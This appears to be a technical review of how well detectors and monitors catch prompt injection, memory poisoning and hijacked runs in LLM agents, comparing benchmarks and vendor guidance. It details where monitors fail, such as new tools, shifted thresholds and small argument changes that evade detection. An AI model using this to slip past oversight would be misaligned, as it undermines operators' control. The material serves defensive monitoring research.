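| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 5% | 32 ms on a graphics processor, 161 ms without |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 10% | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek V3.2 as judge | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 23% | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini as judge | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 17% | 892 ms |
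| Variational autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 8% | Not given |
| Flagging every run | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 100% | None |
| One-class SVM | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 73% | Not given |
| Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 78% | Under 1 ms |

Flagging every run would catch all 836 altered runs and raise 1,000 false alarms, for an F1 of 2 × 836/(2 × 836 + 1,000), or 0.63. The isolation forest and the one-class SVM both scored lower than this. The one-class SVM did about as well as flagging 71% of runs at random, and the isolation forest flagged benign runs more often than altered ones. The variational autoencoder's F1 was only slightly above 0.63, but it could tell altered runs from benign ones, catching 57% of the altered runs with a false-positive rate of about 8%.

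The experiment tested only one choice of features, so it doesn't show that isolation forests are useless for agents. Advani gave the forest the average of each run's step embeddings, which dilutes a single bad step. The inserted steps may even have made runs look more normal, because if steps vary independently, the average of six steps typically lies about 18% closer to the overall mean than the average of four. A forest that also received the number of steps might have done better, since every altered run had gained at least one. Advani didn't test step count by itself either, although a control chart on run length would have been a useful baseline.

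Trajectory Guard also had the task description, which the isolation forest lacked. Advani measured the value of each loss by training the model with one at a time and testing it on a balanced validation set, where flagging every run gives an F1 of 0.67. The model's F1 was 0.75 when trained only to rebuild the steps, 0.82 when trained only to match runs with tasks, and 0.92 when trained to do both. The version that only rebuilds steps is the fairest one to set against the isolation forest, because neither compares a run with its task. Its F1 is only 0.08 above that of flagging every run, so much of Trajectory Guard's advantage seems to come from having the task description.

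Trajectory Guard's F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of 11 or more, mainly because it raised more false alarms on long valid runs. The support agent's typical run of six calls falls between these two groups.

Advani also tested the detector on anomalies that GPT-5 hadn't written. Trajectory Guard caught 86% of 3,802 attacked runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 failed runs from multi-agent systems. These tests contained no benign runs, so they can't be used to estimate a false-positive rate, and a detector that flagged every run in an unfamiliar format would have caught 100%.

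### Other tests of detectors trained only on benign runs

Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, got similarly poor results when they used an isolation forest and a one-class SVM to detect an attack spread over several tool results. They also tried the local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. They trained all three methods only on clean runs, and none had an AUROC above 0.7 when the training and test runs came from the same mix of two tool environments.

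When Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained the detectors in one environment and tested them in the other, the AUROC was at or below chance. In one direction it was below 0.5 for all three detectors, so they tended to rank successful attacks as more normal than safe runs. The researchers also averaged their features over the whole run, and they attribute the failure partly to this because the signs of the attack appear in only one or two steps. Like Advani's experiment, theirs provides little evidence about an isolation forest that uses tool counts, durations or the most unusual step in each run.

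### Metadata, text and labels

Averaged embeddings can work well when a detector is trained on labelled attacks. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* used 605 benign and 3,797 attacked runs from RAS-Eval, covering 80 tasks. The attacks altered tool-call arguments, tool results, or both.

The study compared metadata (the tool's name, a number computed from the arguments and the length of the result) with text embeddings of the arguments and results as inputs. The tree ensembles, logistic regression and the plain neural network received the average and the maximum of these embeddings over the run. GraphSAGE, a neural network for graphs, also used links between consecutive calls and between calls that shared data.

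| Classifier | Input | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | Metadata | 0.640 | – | – |
| Plain neural network | Text | 0.896 | 77% | 14% |
| GraphSAGE | Text | 0.917 | 77% | 11% |
| Logistic regression | Text | 0.917 | 87% | 13% |
| Random forest | Text | 0.974 | 97% | 19% |
| XGBoost | Text | 0.975 | 93% | 7% |

Adding the text helped far more than changing the network. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, matched GraphSAGE, and the tree ensembles did better than both.

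The high scores of XGBoost and the random forest also suggest that averaging may not fully explain Advani's results. These trees used the same sentence encoder as Trajectory Guard, and half of their input was averages. Unlike an isolation forest, they were trained on labels, so they could learn which numbers mattered. However, the data and attacks differed from Advani's, and the trees' input also included the maximum of each number, which may have preserved signs of an attack that the average diluted. Separating these causes would require an experiment that gave the isolation forest and the supervised trees the same input.

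The tests in the table used tasks that were absent from training. When the study instead split the runs at random, so that training and test runs shared tasks, the AUROC of a related graph network rose from 0.640 to 0.898 with metadata and from 0.891 to 0.992 with text. The increase with metadata nearly makes a weak detector look like a good one. A classifier can produce this increase by learning which tools each task uses and how often runs of that task were attacks, without learning what an attack looks like. As with shuffled software logs, the random split gives the detector information it wouldn't have about new tasks.

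Even in the stricter test, the benign runs came from eight language models but every attacked run came from one, glm-4-flash, so the detectors may partly have learned to recognise that model's style. The study found that metadata couldn't identify glm-4-flash, with an AUROC of 0.41 on benign runs, but it didn't rule out that the text could.

Results were much weaker on ATBench, which has 502 benign and 497 unsafe runs. Its attacks are subtler, and its runs typically have only two or three tool calls. A random forest had the best AUROC, 0.784, and caught 61% of attacks while flagging 21% of benign runs.

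Small changes to arguments were also hard to detect. On one test split of RAS-Eval, GraphSAGE caught 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and results, but only 37% of the 57 attacks that changed arguments alone. RECIPIENT also changes only an argument, so a detector like this could easily miss it.

The main drawback of this approach is that it needs many labelled runs. A graph network reached an average AUROC of 0.94 with all the training labels but 0.80 with a tenth of them, which is still roughly 350 runs, about 300 of them attacks. First training the network on benign runs without labels was meant to reduce this need, but on RAS-Eval it didn't improve the result at any number of labels, and with a tenth of them the AUROC was worse, at 0.69.

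### False alarms in seven multi-agent applications

Solomon and colleagues used benign runs alone to train the detectors in LumiMAS, a monitoring system for groups of agents that work together. They collected over 2,000 benign runs for each of seven applications, including a trip planner, a writer of Instagram posts and a team that analyses home inspections. Each application had three to five agents. The researchers then caused failures or waited for them to occur:

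- In direct prompt injection, the user's request contained false information, an instruction that exhausted the system's resources, or a hidden trigger.
- In indirect prompt injection, a malicious website lured an agent into following link after link.
- In memory poisoning, the database that the agents consulted contained false information.
- Hallucination and bias occurred naturally in two applications built to provoke them.

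LumiMAS uses three autoencoders. One, an LSTM autoencoder, takes 35 measurements of each agent's work, such as duration, token counts and tool failures. Another takes embeddings of the language model's outputs. The third, which is smaller, combines the compressed representations that the first two produce. The researchers compared these with LogBERT, which received only the sequence of event types, and with GPT-4o as a judge.

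The table shows false-positive rates, with recall in brackets, for applications built on one software platform, with agents that use GPT-4o mini. Each figure is an average over five repetitions, and the figures for direct prompt injection are also averaged over its three variants.

| Failure | Measurements | Text | Combined | LogBERT | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 13% (64%) | 20% (63%) | 12% (65%) | 41% (42%) | 6% (21%) |
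| Bias | 46% (63%) | 44% (67%) | 33% (65%) | 87% (89%) | 11% (93%) |
| Direct prompt injection | 40% (83%) | 23% (87%) | 24% (84%) | 72% (87%) | 49% (90%) |
| Indirect prompt injection | 9% (97%) | 9% (91%) | 6% (94%) | 5% (97%) | 87% (97%) |
| Memory poisoning | 75% (80%) | 28% (71%) | 65% (61%) | 40% (86%) | 30% (89%) |

LogBERT did best on indirect prompt injection, with a false-positive rate of 5.2%, because following one link after another changes the sequence of events. Failures that change only the wording of outputs leave that sequence mostly unchanged. On hallucination, LogBERT flagged nearly equal shares of good and bad runs, and its results varied so much between repetitions that it apparently flagged almost everything in some and almost nothing in others. Its average F1 across all the failures was 0.668, about what flagging every run would score.

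An operator may not need a Transformer to detect indirect prompt injection. The measurement-based autoencoder caught the same share of these attacks, with a false-positive rate of 9%, and one of its inputs was a count of repeated actions. As with LOOP, a control chart on the number of tool calls might have been enough, but the researchers didn't test one.

The combined autoencoder had an average false-positive rate of 26.7% over the seven failure scenarios, counting each variant of direct prompt injection separately. For the support agent, that would mean about 2,600 false alerts a day. The autoencoder that read only text did slightly better on the same averages, with a false-positive rate of 24.5% and an F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.75 for the combined version. Solomon and colleagues nevertheless describe the combined version as the most stable.

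Memory poisoning explains most of the difference. False information in a database hardly affects how long an agent works or how many tokens it uses, so the measurements helped little. Adding them to the text raised the false-positive rate from 28% to 65.4%, and the combined detector flagged benign runs more often than poisoned ones. A later version joined the measurements and text before compressing them instead of afterwards. This cut the false-positive rate on memory poisoning to 38% and raised recall to 82%, but made the results on hallucination and bias worse.

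The false-positive rate varied with the type of failure, even though benign runs contain no failure. This is partly because each type occurred in a different application, with its own benign runs, and partly because Solomon and colleagues chose each threshold for the best F1. That choice favours flagging nearly everything when a detector can barely tell failed runs from benign ones. With a fixed limit on false alarms, the combined detector would probably have shown low recall on memory poisoning instead of a high false-positive rate.

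False-positive rates also varied with the software platform. For a trip planner, the text autoencoder's rate fell from 23% on the first platform to 9% on the second, while the combined version's rose from 24% to 38%. For an application that writes short stories, the combined version caught 99% of attacks and flagged 1% of benign runs. Each test set had only 100 benign runs, so a measured rate of 1% is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. Even so, the range of false-positive rates, from 1% to 65%, is too wide to be chance, and an operator can't assume that a published rate will apply to a different agent.

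With the trip planner's settings, the combined detector took under five minutes to train on a GPU or 68 minutes on a CPU. The autoencoder that read only measurements took about a minute on a CPU. An operator could therefore retrain any of the detectors overnight, but collecting 2,000 benign runs after each major change to the agent would be harder.

### Language models as judges

A language model used as a judge needs no baseline, because its prompt describes what counts as a failure. In Advani's test, the best judge had an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.92 for Trajectory Guard. *TrajAD*, however, found that general-purpose models struggle to identify anomalous runs. Its anomalies may have been harder to detect, because they came from altering a step in a good run and continuing from there, while the steps Advani inserted had no effect on the rest of the run.

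The judge's accuracy varied widely across the LumiMAS tests. It flagged 93% of biased runs and only 11% of benign ones in the same application, but it missed 79% of hallucinations. In the indirect prompt injection tests, it flagged 87% of benign runs. This may be partly because it examined each agent's input and output separately. If one flagged agent is enough to flag the whole run, a judge that wrongly and independently flags each of five agents 34% of the time will flag about 87% of benign runs.

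A larger model wasn't always a better judge. GPT-4o mini found 42% of the hallucinations, twice as many as GPT-4o, with a slightly lower false-positive rate. Giving the GPT-4o judge web tools reduced its average false-positive rate from 40% to 34% but also reduced recall from 81% to 78%. Most of the judges in these two studies were models from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

Judges are slower than the trained detectors. In the LumiMAS tests, the GPT-4o judge took 8.4 seconds on average, compared with 0.06 seconds for the combined autoencoder. Advani's judges took 0.6 to 0.9 seconds per run, probably because they had less text to read. They read only a task and a list of steps.

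At 8.4 seconds per run, one judge would take about 23 hours to check the support agent's 10,000 daily runs. An operator who reviews alerts the next morning could accept that, or run several judges at once. The delay matters more if the judge must approve a reply before the agent sends it. Cost is also a concern because the GPT-4o judge used about 4,000 tokens per run, or roughly 40 million a day for the support agent.

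Solomon and colleagues reduced the delay and cost by using a language model only for runs that an autoencoder had already flagged. The model assigns each flagged run to one of the five failure types or marks it as benign, which cancels the alert. In a single round of tests on the seven scenarios, adding the model lowered the combined detector's average false-positive rate from 28% to 10%. Average recall also fell, from 76% to 68%, because the model dismissed some real failures. The GPT-4o judge alone had higher recall, at 81%, but four times as many false positives.

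With these rates, the support agent's classifier would read about 2,800 runs a day instead of 10,000. It would still pass on about 990 false alerts, along with 68 true ones if 1% of runs were bad. Its prompt described the types of failure that the researchers had caused, which helped it in the tests. It was better at dismissing benign runs than at explaining bad ones, and often labelled attacks as hallucinations. It can therefore help an operator decide which alerts to read, but the cause it gives is unreliable.

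### Mistakes that agents make themselves

Researchers can reliably label inserted steps and planted instructions, but an agent's own mistakes may look different. For *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) collected such mistakes by having groups of agents work through virtual escape rooms. Each room consists of puzzles made from smaller problems with known answers, so software can label every action as right or wrong without a human reviewer. The full data set has 5,200 runs from five language models.

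The researchers tested 25 detectors on 17,180 actions, about 20% of them wrong. The detectors ranged from methods that read tables of features, such as token counts and embeddings, to language-model judges. The main finding was that detectors depended heavily on labelled examples, which agrees with the studies of attacks. The advantage of having labels was about 1.5 times as large as on ordinary tabular data. Performance also varied with the language model behind the agents, and mistakes in long-term planning were among the hardest to detect.

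Depending on the model, between 8% and 30% of failures occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved. An operator who charts only the share of resolved tickets would miss these failures. Whether they deserve an alert depends on the agent's job, since a wasted search may not matter but an unnecessary look at a customer's records might.

### Comparisons that are still missing

Abbasi and colleagues searched for studies up to September 2026 that proposed or tested detectors on agents' traces, and found eleven. They acknowledge that their search wasn't systematic and may have missed some. They describe the detectors as rules, automata, language-model overseers, and learned models of sequences, graphs or whole runs. They mention no control charts or isolation forests in this description, although one of the eleven studies, Advani's, used an isolation forest as a baseline.

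Four families of method form six pairs, and only two of these pairs appear to have a direct comparison on the same agent data. Advani compared an isolation forest with a sequence model. Kumar and colleagues compared a control chart with a simple rule, the fixed limit on steps. No published experiment appears to compare the other four pairs:

- rules and isolation forests
- rules and sequence models
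- control charts and isolation forests
- control charts and sequence models

Dubey's experiment applied a CUSUM to a neural network's prediction errors, so it combined the last pair of methods instead of comparing them. Sequeira and colleagues compared rules with XGBoost, which learns from labelled attacks and belongs to none of the four families.

Praetor's blocks caused 2% of benign tasks to fail in Dang's tests, and Trajectory Guard flagged about 5% of benign runs in Advani's. The two sets of tests used different agents, anomalies and definitions of a false alarm, so comparing these figures doesn't show whether an automaton or an autoencoder would raise fewer false alarms on the support agent.

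## Tests with rare attacks, new tools and new data

Trajectory Guard's false-positive rate of 5% comes from a test in which 46% of the runs were anomalous and the benign runs came from the same two collections as the training data. If only 2% of runs were anomalous, the detector's precision would fall from 94% to about 27%. Abbasi and colleagues found that such favourable test conditions are common. In the eleven evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Eight included some change between training and test data, such as new tasks. Six had no test on a second benchmark or data source, and the other five had only a partial one.

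Abbasi and colleagues then ran the missing tests. They calculated precision for rarer attacks, removed familiar tools, and tested detectors on a different benchmark from the one used in training.

### Detectors that learned from labelled attacks

They trained five main detectors:

- The behaviour model is a logistic regression on the ten features of general behaviour, which name no tool.
- The combined model is a logistic regression on those features and the number of calls to each tool.
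- The gated recurrent unit reads the sequence of tool names and also receives the ten features.
- The step-embedding model is a small Transformer that reads an embedding of each step's text.
- The word-frequency model is a logistic regression on how often words and pairs of words occur in the run's full text.

All five learned from runs labelled as attacked or not. The recurrent unit most resembles the sequence models described earlier, but it learned to separate attacked runs from the rest, not to predict the next call. Abbasi and colleagues tested no isolation forests, control charts or autoencoders. Their results apply by analogy to detectors trained only on benign runs, and the analogy is stronger for failures that don't depend on the labels.

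The training data came from the synthetic benchmark in *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026). It contains 12,536 runs about e-mail, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. The language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote each run in one go, including the tool results, without any agent being run. In 5,536 runs the agent obeys a planted instruction, and in 1,500 it reads one and refuses to follow it. Another 4,000 are plainly benign, and 1,500 are hard negatives, such as a run with a genuine request to forward a document to the company's own audit address.

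Invented runs help show how a detector responds when one thing changes, such as the tool names. They can't show how varied real benign runs are, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that transfer to production agents is untested.

The second benchmark, AgentDojo, has recordings of language models working in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Abbasi and colleagues used 392 benign runs and 2,294 in which an attack succeeded.

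### Precision at a 2% attack rate

The table gives results on AgentDrift's test runs, using thresholds that flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data. The false-positive rates are for a mix of 73% plainly benign runs and 27% hard negatives.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 80% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
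| Combined model | 0.879 | 77% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Gated recurrent unit | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Word-frequency model | 0.999 | 76% | 0%, at most 0.4% | At least 77% |

The recurrent unit's AUROC is only 0.057 above the combined model's, but its precision is three times as high. The recurrent unit would still raise about three false alerts for every true one. If only 0.1% of runs were attacked, the combined model's precision would fall to 0.4%, or one true alert in every 250.

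A stricter threshold would raise precision but lower recall. At 2% prevalence, precision averaged over all levels of recall was 23% for the combined model and 38% for the recurrent unit.

Precision also depended on the choice of harmless runs. The combined model flagged 11.8% of plainly benign runs and 38.7% of hard negatives. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were plainly benign and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. These figures exclude runs in which the agent refused the planted instruction. The model flagged 21.8% of those runs, and some operators would welcome the alerts because they reveal an attempted attack.

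*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) reports the best published result on this benchmark. Its Transformer, trained on AgentDrift's labelled steps, reached an F1 of 0.983 on tasks absent from training. It caught 763 of 775 attacks and wrongly flagged 14 of 947 other runs. By the same calculation, those rates would give a precision of about 58% if 2% of runs were attacks. Moving the threshold would correct few of the errors, because the model gave 11 of the 12 missed attacks an attack probability below 0.12 and 12 of the 14 false alarms one above 0.99.

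### When the tools are new

Tool coverage is the share of tool calls in the test data that use a tool also found in the training data. Suppose the support agent's developers replace search_tickets with a new tool, find_tickets. Two of the six calls in a typical run are searches, so coverage falls to 67%. If they also replace read_ticket, which accounts for another two calls, coverage falls to 33%.

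To measure the effect, Abbasi and colleagues hid a random share of the tool names in AgentDrift's test runs and changed nothing else.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Gated recurrent unit | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

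The order of the three detectors reversed, with the recurrent unit going from best with familiar tools to worst with unfamiliar ones. The order changed somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage, so an operator could lose the advantage of a more complex detector long before every tool is new. At these rates, the recurrent unit would raise about 450 false alerts a day on the support agent's 9,900 daily benign runs with familiar tools, and about 7,300 with unfamiliar ones.

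The cause is that no training run contained an unknown tool. The recurrent unit represents each known tool by 32 numbers, which training adjusts, and uses another set of 32 for any unknown tool. Training therefore never fitted that set to data. In a further test, Abbasi and colleagues trained on four of AgentDrift's domains and tested on the fifth, whose tools were all new. The numbers for unknown tools raised the average score of harmless runs by 6.5 logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, and a shift of 6.5 turns an estimated attack probability of 1% into about 87%.

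The combined model has a similar problem. When runs use only unknown tools, their counts for all known tools are zero, so the tool counts add the same constant to every score. This constant multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven, which causes false alarms. It doesn't change the order of the runs, which now depends only on the ten behaviour features. But the combined model learned the weights for those features together with the weights for the tool counts, and they rank these runs worse than the behaviour model's weights do.

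Abbasi and colleagues repaired most of the damage with dropout. During training, they randomly replaced each tool name with the unknown symbol 20% of the time, so the recurrent unit learned to cope with it. Its false-positive rate then stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% at every level of coverage, and its AUROC with familiar tools was 0.943, no worse than before. With no familiar tools, dropout raised the AUROC from 0.674 to 0.794, still below the behaviour model's 0.830.

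This failure doesn't depend on labels, so a next-call predictor with one symbol for all unknown tools probably shares it. However, dropout could make such a predictor miss NEW TOOL. If training hides the tool names in a fifth of the calls the model has to predict, the model learns to give an unknown tool a probability of about 0.2. The call to export_all would then have a surprisal of only −ln 0.2, or 1.6 nats. An operator could instead hide names only in the earlier calls used as context. The first call to a new tool should then still raise an alert, and the calls after it should get sensible predictions.

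Rankings probably reverse more often in the synthetic data than they would in practice. AgentDrift's five domains have no tools in common, whereas a software release usually adds or renames a few. When Abbasi and colleagues held out one AgentDojo environment at a time, the combined model didn't consistently perform worse than the behaviour model. But the untrained input is a flaw in the detector's design and would exist with any training data that lacks unknown tools.

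New tasks did little to reduce detection performance when the tools stayed the same. In AgentDrift, where all tasks in a domain share one set of tools, a logistic regression on tool counts alone had an AUROC of 0.788 on unseen tasks and 0.777 on the ordinary test set. The metadata classifier in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* did much worse on new tasks, but in that paper different tasks used different tools.

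### Good rankings with bad thresholds

A threshold can fail on a new domain even when all of a detector's inputs are trained. The step-embedding model reads a tool's name as text, so an unfamiliar name still gets a meaningful embedding. Abbasi and colleagues tested it on each of five domains after training it on the other four, and its AUROC stayed between 0.904 and 0.959. But the scores of harmless runs rose by 5.2 to 7.4 logits in the medical, coding and web domains, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% on the ordinary test set to 4.6%, 4.9% and 10.6%. For the support agent, a rate of 10.6% would mean more than 1,000 false alerts a day instead of about 10.

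At the same threshold, by contrast, the detector caught only 35% of attacks in banking and 62% in e-mail, compared with 80% on the ordinary test set. An operator would see few alerts and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

Abbasi and colleagues trained the recurrent unit three times from different random starting values. Each version's threshold failed in every new domain, but some versions flagged too many runs where others flagged too few, so an operator could not predict the direction of the failure by training the same design again. The behaviour model's threshold held in four of the five domains, but the model was the weakest detector on the ordinary test set. An operator may therefore have to choose between a better ranking and more predictable alerts.

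These shifts needn't be as large for a detector trained only on benign runs, but its threshold would be exposed to the same risk.

### From one benchmark to another

None of the five detectors trained on AgentDrift beat chance when tested on AgentDojo. To find out whether AgentDojo was too difficult, Abbasi and colleagues also trained each type of detector on AgentDojo and tested it on held-out tasks.

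| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo after training there |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined model | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Gated recurrent unit | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step-embedding model | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word-frequency model | 0.520 | 0.996 |

At its old threshold, the combined model flagged 22.4% of benign runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones. Only 7.5% of AgentDojo's tool calls used a tool that appeared in AgentDrift's training data, but unknown tools can't fully explain the failure, because the behaviour model ignores tool names and failed too.

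The two benchmarks also differ in how people made the attacks, which models produced the runs and what counts as a successful hijack, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the result. It also tests the move between benchmarks in only one direction, and a single model, an early version of GPT-4o, produced 81% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs. A smaller change, such as moving a detector between two support agents at the same company, might harm detection less.

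The choice of harmless runs again affected the result. When Abbasi and colleagues added 4,987 failed attacks to the benign AgentDojo runs, the recurrent unit's AUROC rose from 0.513 to 0.645. The rise came from the unit giving failed attacks lower scores than benign runs, which made the average comparison with hijacked runs easier. It was no better at separating hijacked runs from benign ones.

Detectors that don't learn from labelled attacks can also transfer poorly. Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained an isolation forest on clean runs, and it failed in a new tool environment.

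### How data generation can produce near-perfect scores

The word-frequency model had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, although it ignores the order of the steps. It succeeded because the language model had written each type of run from a separate set of instructions, so the wording differed between types. The word "2026", for example, occurs in 74% of the benign training runs and 5% of the attacked ones. Removing all digits changed the AUROC by at most 0.001, because many other words also distinguished the types.

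Pinjari and Saint-Germain had measured several of these patterns themselves. One invented internet domain appears in 28.9% of the planted instructions, and three quarters of the hard negatives mention $5,000. Because of a timing fault in the generation software, different types of run also had different sets of invented people. A lookup table based only on which set appeared with which type classified 86.1% of test runs correctly, compared with 55.8% for always guessing the more common class.

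Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested whether shortcuts could solve the benchmark by training a logistic regression on six surface features, including suspicious keywords and outside addresses. It caught only 55.4% of attacks and had an AUROC of 0.734, so they concluded that detecting the rest requires reading the sequence. The word-frequency model's score of 0.999 undermines that conclusion because it shows that the six features missed shortcuts. DriftNet's high F1 may also depend on such shortcuts, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain say they can't rule out that it relies on the generator's style.

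Abbasi and colleagues found a simpler shortcut in AgentDojo's recordings. At least one of five fixed phrases occurred in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in none of the benign ones. A rule that looks for these phrases has an AUROC of 0.998. The phrases also occur in 94.7% of failed attacks, so the rule mostly detects attempted attacks, whether or not they succeed.

Neither shortcut would help the support agent, because its attackers have no reason to use a benchmark's wording. More generally, detectors that rely on quantities an attacker controls can fail when the attacker changes them.

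### A monitor that compares actions with the request

AlignmentCheck, a prompt that Meta released as part of its LlamaFirewall security software, was the only detector that worked on both benchmarks, and it had not been trained on either. It has a language model judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions so far, whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. The model receives tool names and arguments but not tool results, so its input doesn't include the planted instruction.

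Abbasi and colleagues ran the prompt with two models and flagged a run if the model objected to any step.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on AgentDojo | 0.930 | 0.934 |
| Hijacked AgentDojo runs flagged | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Benign AgentDojo runs flagged | 17.3% | 3.8% |
| Precision on AgentDojo at 2% prevalence | 9.6% | 32.0% |
| Harmless AgentDrift runs flagged | 22.1% | 31.3% |
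| Precision on AgentDrift at 2% prevalence | 7.3% | 5.4% |

Both versions ranked AgentDojo runs well, but most of their alerts would be false if attacks were rare. Claude's precision of 32% has a 95% interval from 20% to 59%. Its false-positive rate was eight times as high on AgentDrift, so a rate measured in one setting can't be relied on in another, even for a detector that needs no training. The AgentDojo results may also be too optimistic, because Meta had evaluated the prompt on that benchmark.

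The monitor depends on the meaning of tool names. Hiding all of them lowered the Llama version's AUROC on AgentDrift from 0.856 to 0.765. The monitor was better than the word-frequency model at ignoring failed attacks, even after the word-frequency model had trained on AgentDojo. The Llama version flagged 21% of runs with failed attacks and the Claude version 6%, compared with 31% for the word-frequency model.

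This method makes the comparison that RECIPIENT requires, but it would need changes to work on the support agent. That agent receives the customer's request as a tool result, and AlignmentCheck leaves out tool results. The operator would have to add the ticket to the prompt, and an attacker may have written part of the ticket. The monitor also calls a language model at every step, which is about 60,000 calls a day for the support agent.

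### Detectors that read prompts and tool results

Other tests in 2026 found similar problems in detectors that examine a piece of text instead of a whole run. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models as they read prompts from 18 data sets. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same data sets, but 0.912 when each data set in turn was left out of training. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

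Six of the data sets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a classifier could often label a prompt correctly by recognising which data set it came from. A separate classifier identified the source 96.6% of the time. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including giving some examples more weight, but none closed the gap. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) raise a related problem with detectors that read the internal activations of an agent's model. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, a case study of one model and one benchmark, they argue that a high AUROC on clean and attacked inputs isn't enough to show that a detector recognises malicious content.

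Some detectors do transfer to new domains. *AlignSentinel* (2026) reports strong results for a detector trained on four domains and tested on four others and on two outside benchmarks.

Liu (2026) compared fifteen released detectors that check each tool result before the agent reads it, in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. Liu obtained tool results that were certain to be benign by running the correct tool calls for each benchmark task without a language model or an attacker. PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA, a benchmark of e-mails, tables and code. It caught 95.1% of planted instructions there at a 1% false-positive rate, but 2.1% on AgentDojo. Its training data had included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs.

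Horizon-Labs' detector, which did best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on text that resembles agents' inputs. It caught 82.2% of planted instructions on AgentDojo and all of those on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, again at a 1% false-positive rate. Liu searched the detector's training sources for the test attacks and found none, though the search could detect only exact copies. Training on text that resembles agents' inputs may therefore matter more than training on the same attacks.

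False-positive rates were more consistent than recall in relative terms. Detectors that flagged many benign tool results on AgentDojo tended to do so on τ-bench too, but the rates themselves changed a lot. Prismor's rose from 6.5% on AgentDojo to 46.2% on τ-bench, while Prompt Guard 1's fell from 31.9% to 4.8%. False-positive rates on ordinary text were poor predictors of the rates on either benchmark. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business e-mails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's benign tool results, enough to interrupt 69% of the tasks.

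An operator can repeat this part of Liu's experiment without any attacks. For the support agent, the operator would run the correct calls for a few hundred known tickets in a test copy of the ticket system and count how many of the results the detector flags.

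## What deployed systems use and report

Few companies publish error rates for the agent detectors they use or sell. Amazon and Google describe how operators should monitor agents but give no false-positive rates. Most available measurements come from one small open-source project and from AI companies that use language models to watch coding agents.

### AWS: baselines, containment and control charts

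Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises operators to build a separate baseline for each agent. Its *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests tracking how many e-mails a customer-support agent sends and how often it retrieves data across customers. Amazon's CloudWatch service then learns a band of normal values for each measurement and raises an alarm when a value falls outside it. AWS claims that these adaptive bands cause fewer false positives than fixed thresholds but gives no figures.

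The guidance ties alerts to containment. When an anomaly is severe enough, software should automatically do the following:

1. Save the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations for investigators.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials by attaching a policy that denies every action.
3. Notify the workflows that depend on the agent, so that they can switch to a fallback.

Stopping the agent's process isn't enough, because the agent could restart with the same permissions. AWS also recommends requiring more than one person to approve an agent's return to service.

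Automatic containment makes false alarms much more disruptive. At a 0.5% false-alarm rate, the support agent's detector raises about 50 false alerts a day, and isolating the agent each time would close the help desk. AWS lets the operator set the severity threshold. One option is to send alerts about single runs to a reviewer and isolate the agent only for alarms that are rarely false, such as those from the CUSUM that raises one false alarm every 52 days.

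AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends detecting gradual changes with control charts and change-point detection, which estimates when a series moved to a new level. AWS advises basing the baseline on real use, including busy and quiet periods, because production performance may differ from the targets set before release. The advice is for AI systems in general, and AWS doesn't support it with tests on agent runs.

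### Google: three layers of analysis

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a product that passes an agent's logs through three layers. Fast statistical and small machine-learning models first flag unusual sessions. A slower analysis of those sessions then produces a verdict and a written explanation. The last layer examines individual tool calls and their parameters.

Google Cloud's product looks for misused tools, abused privileges, failures that spread through a workflow, agents that abandon their role, and runaway use of computing resources. LOOP and RECIPIENT would each fit one of these categories, but Google Cloud gives no recall or false-positive rate for any of them. RECIPIENT looks normal enough to get past the first layer easily, so the slower analysis would never run on it.

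The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it adds no delay but can't stop a reply before the agent sends it. Operators must request access and record the agent's prompts and responses, which may contain customers' data.

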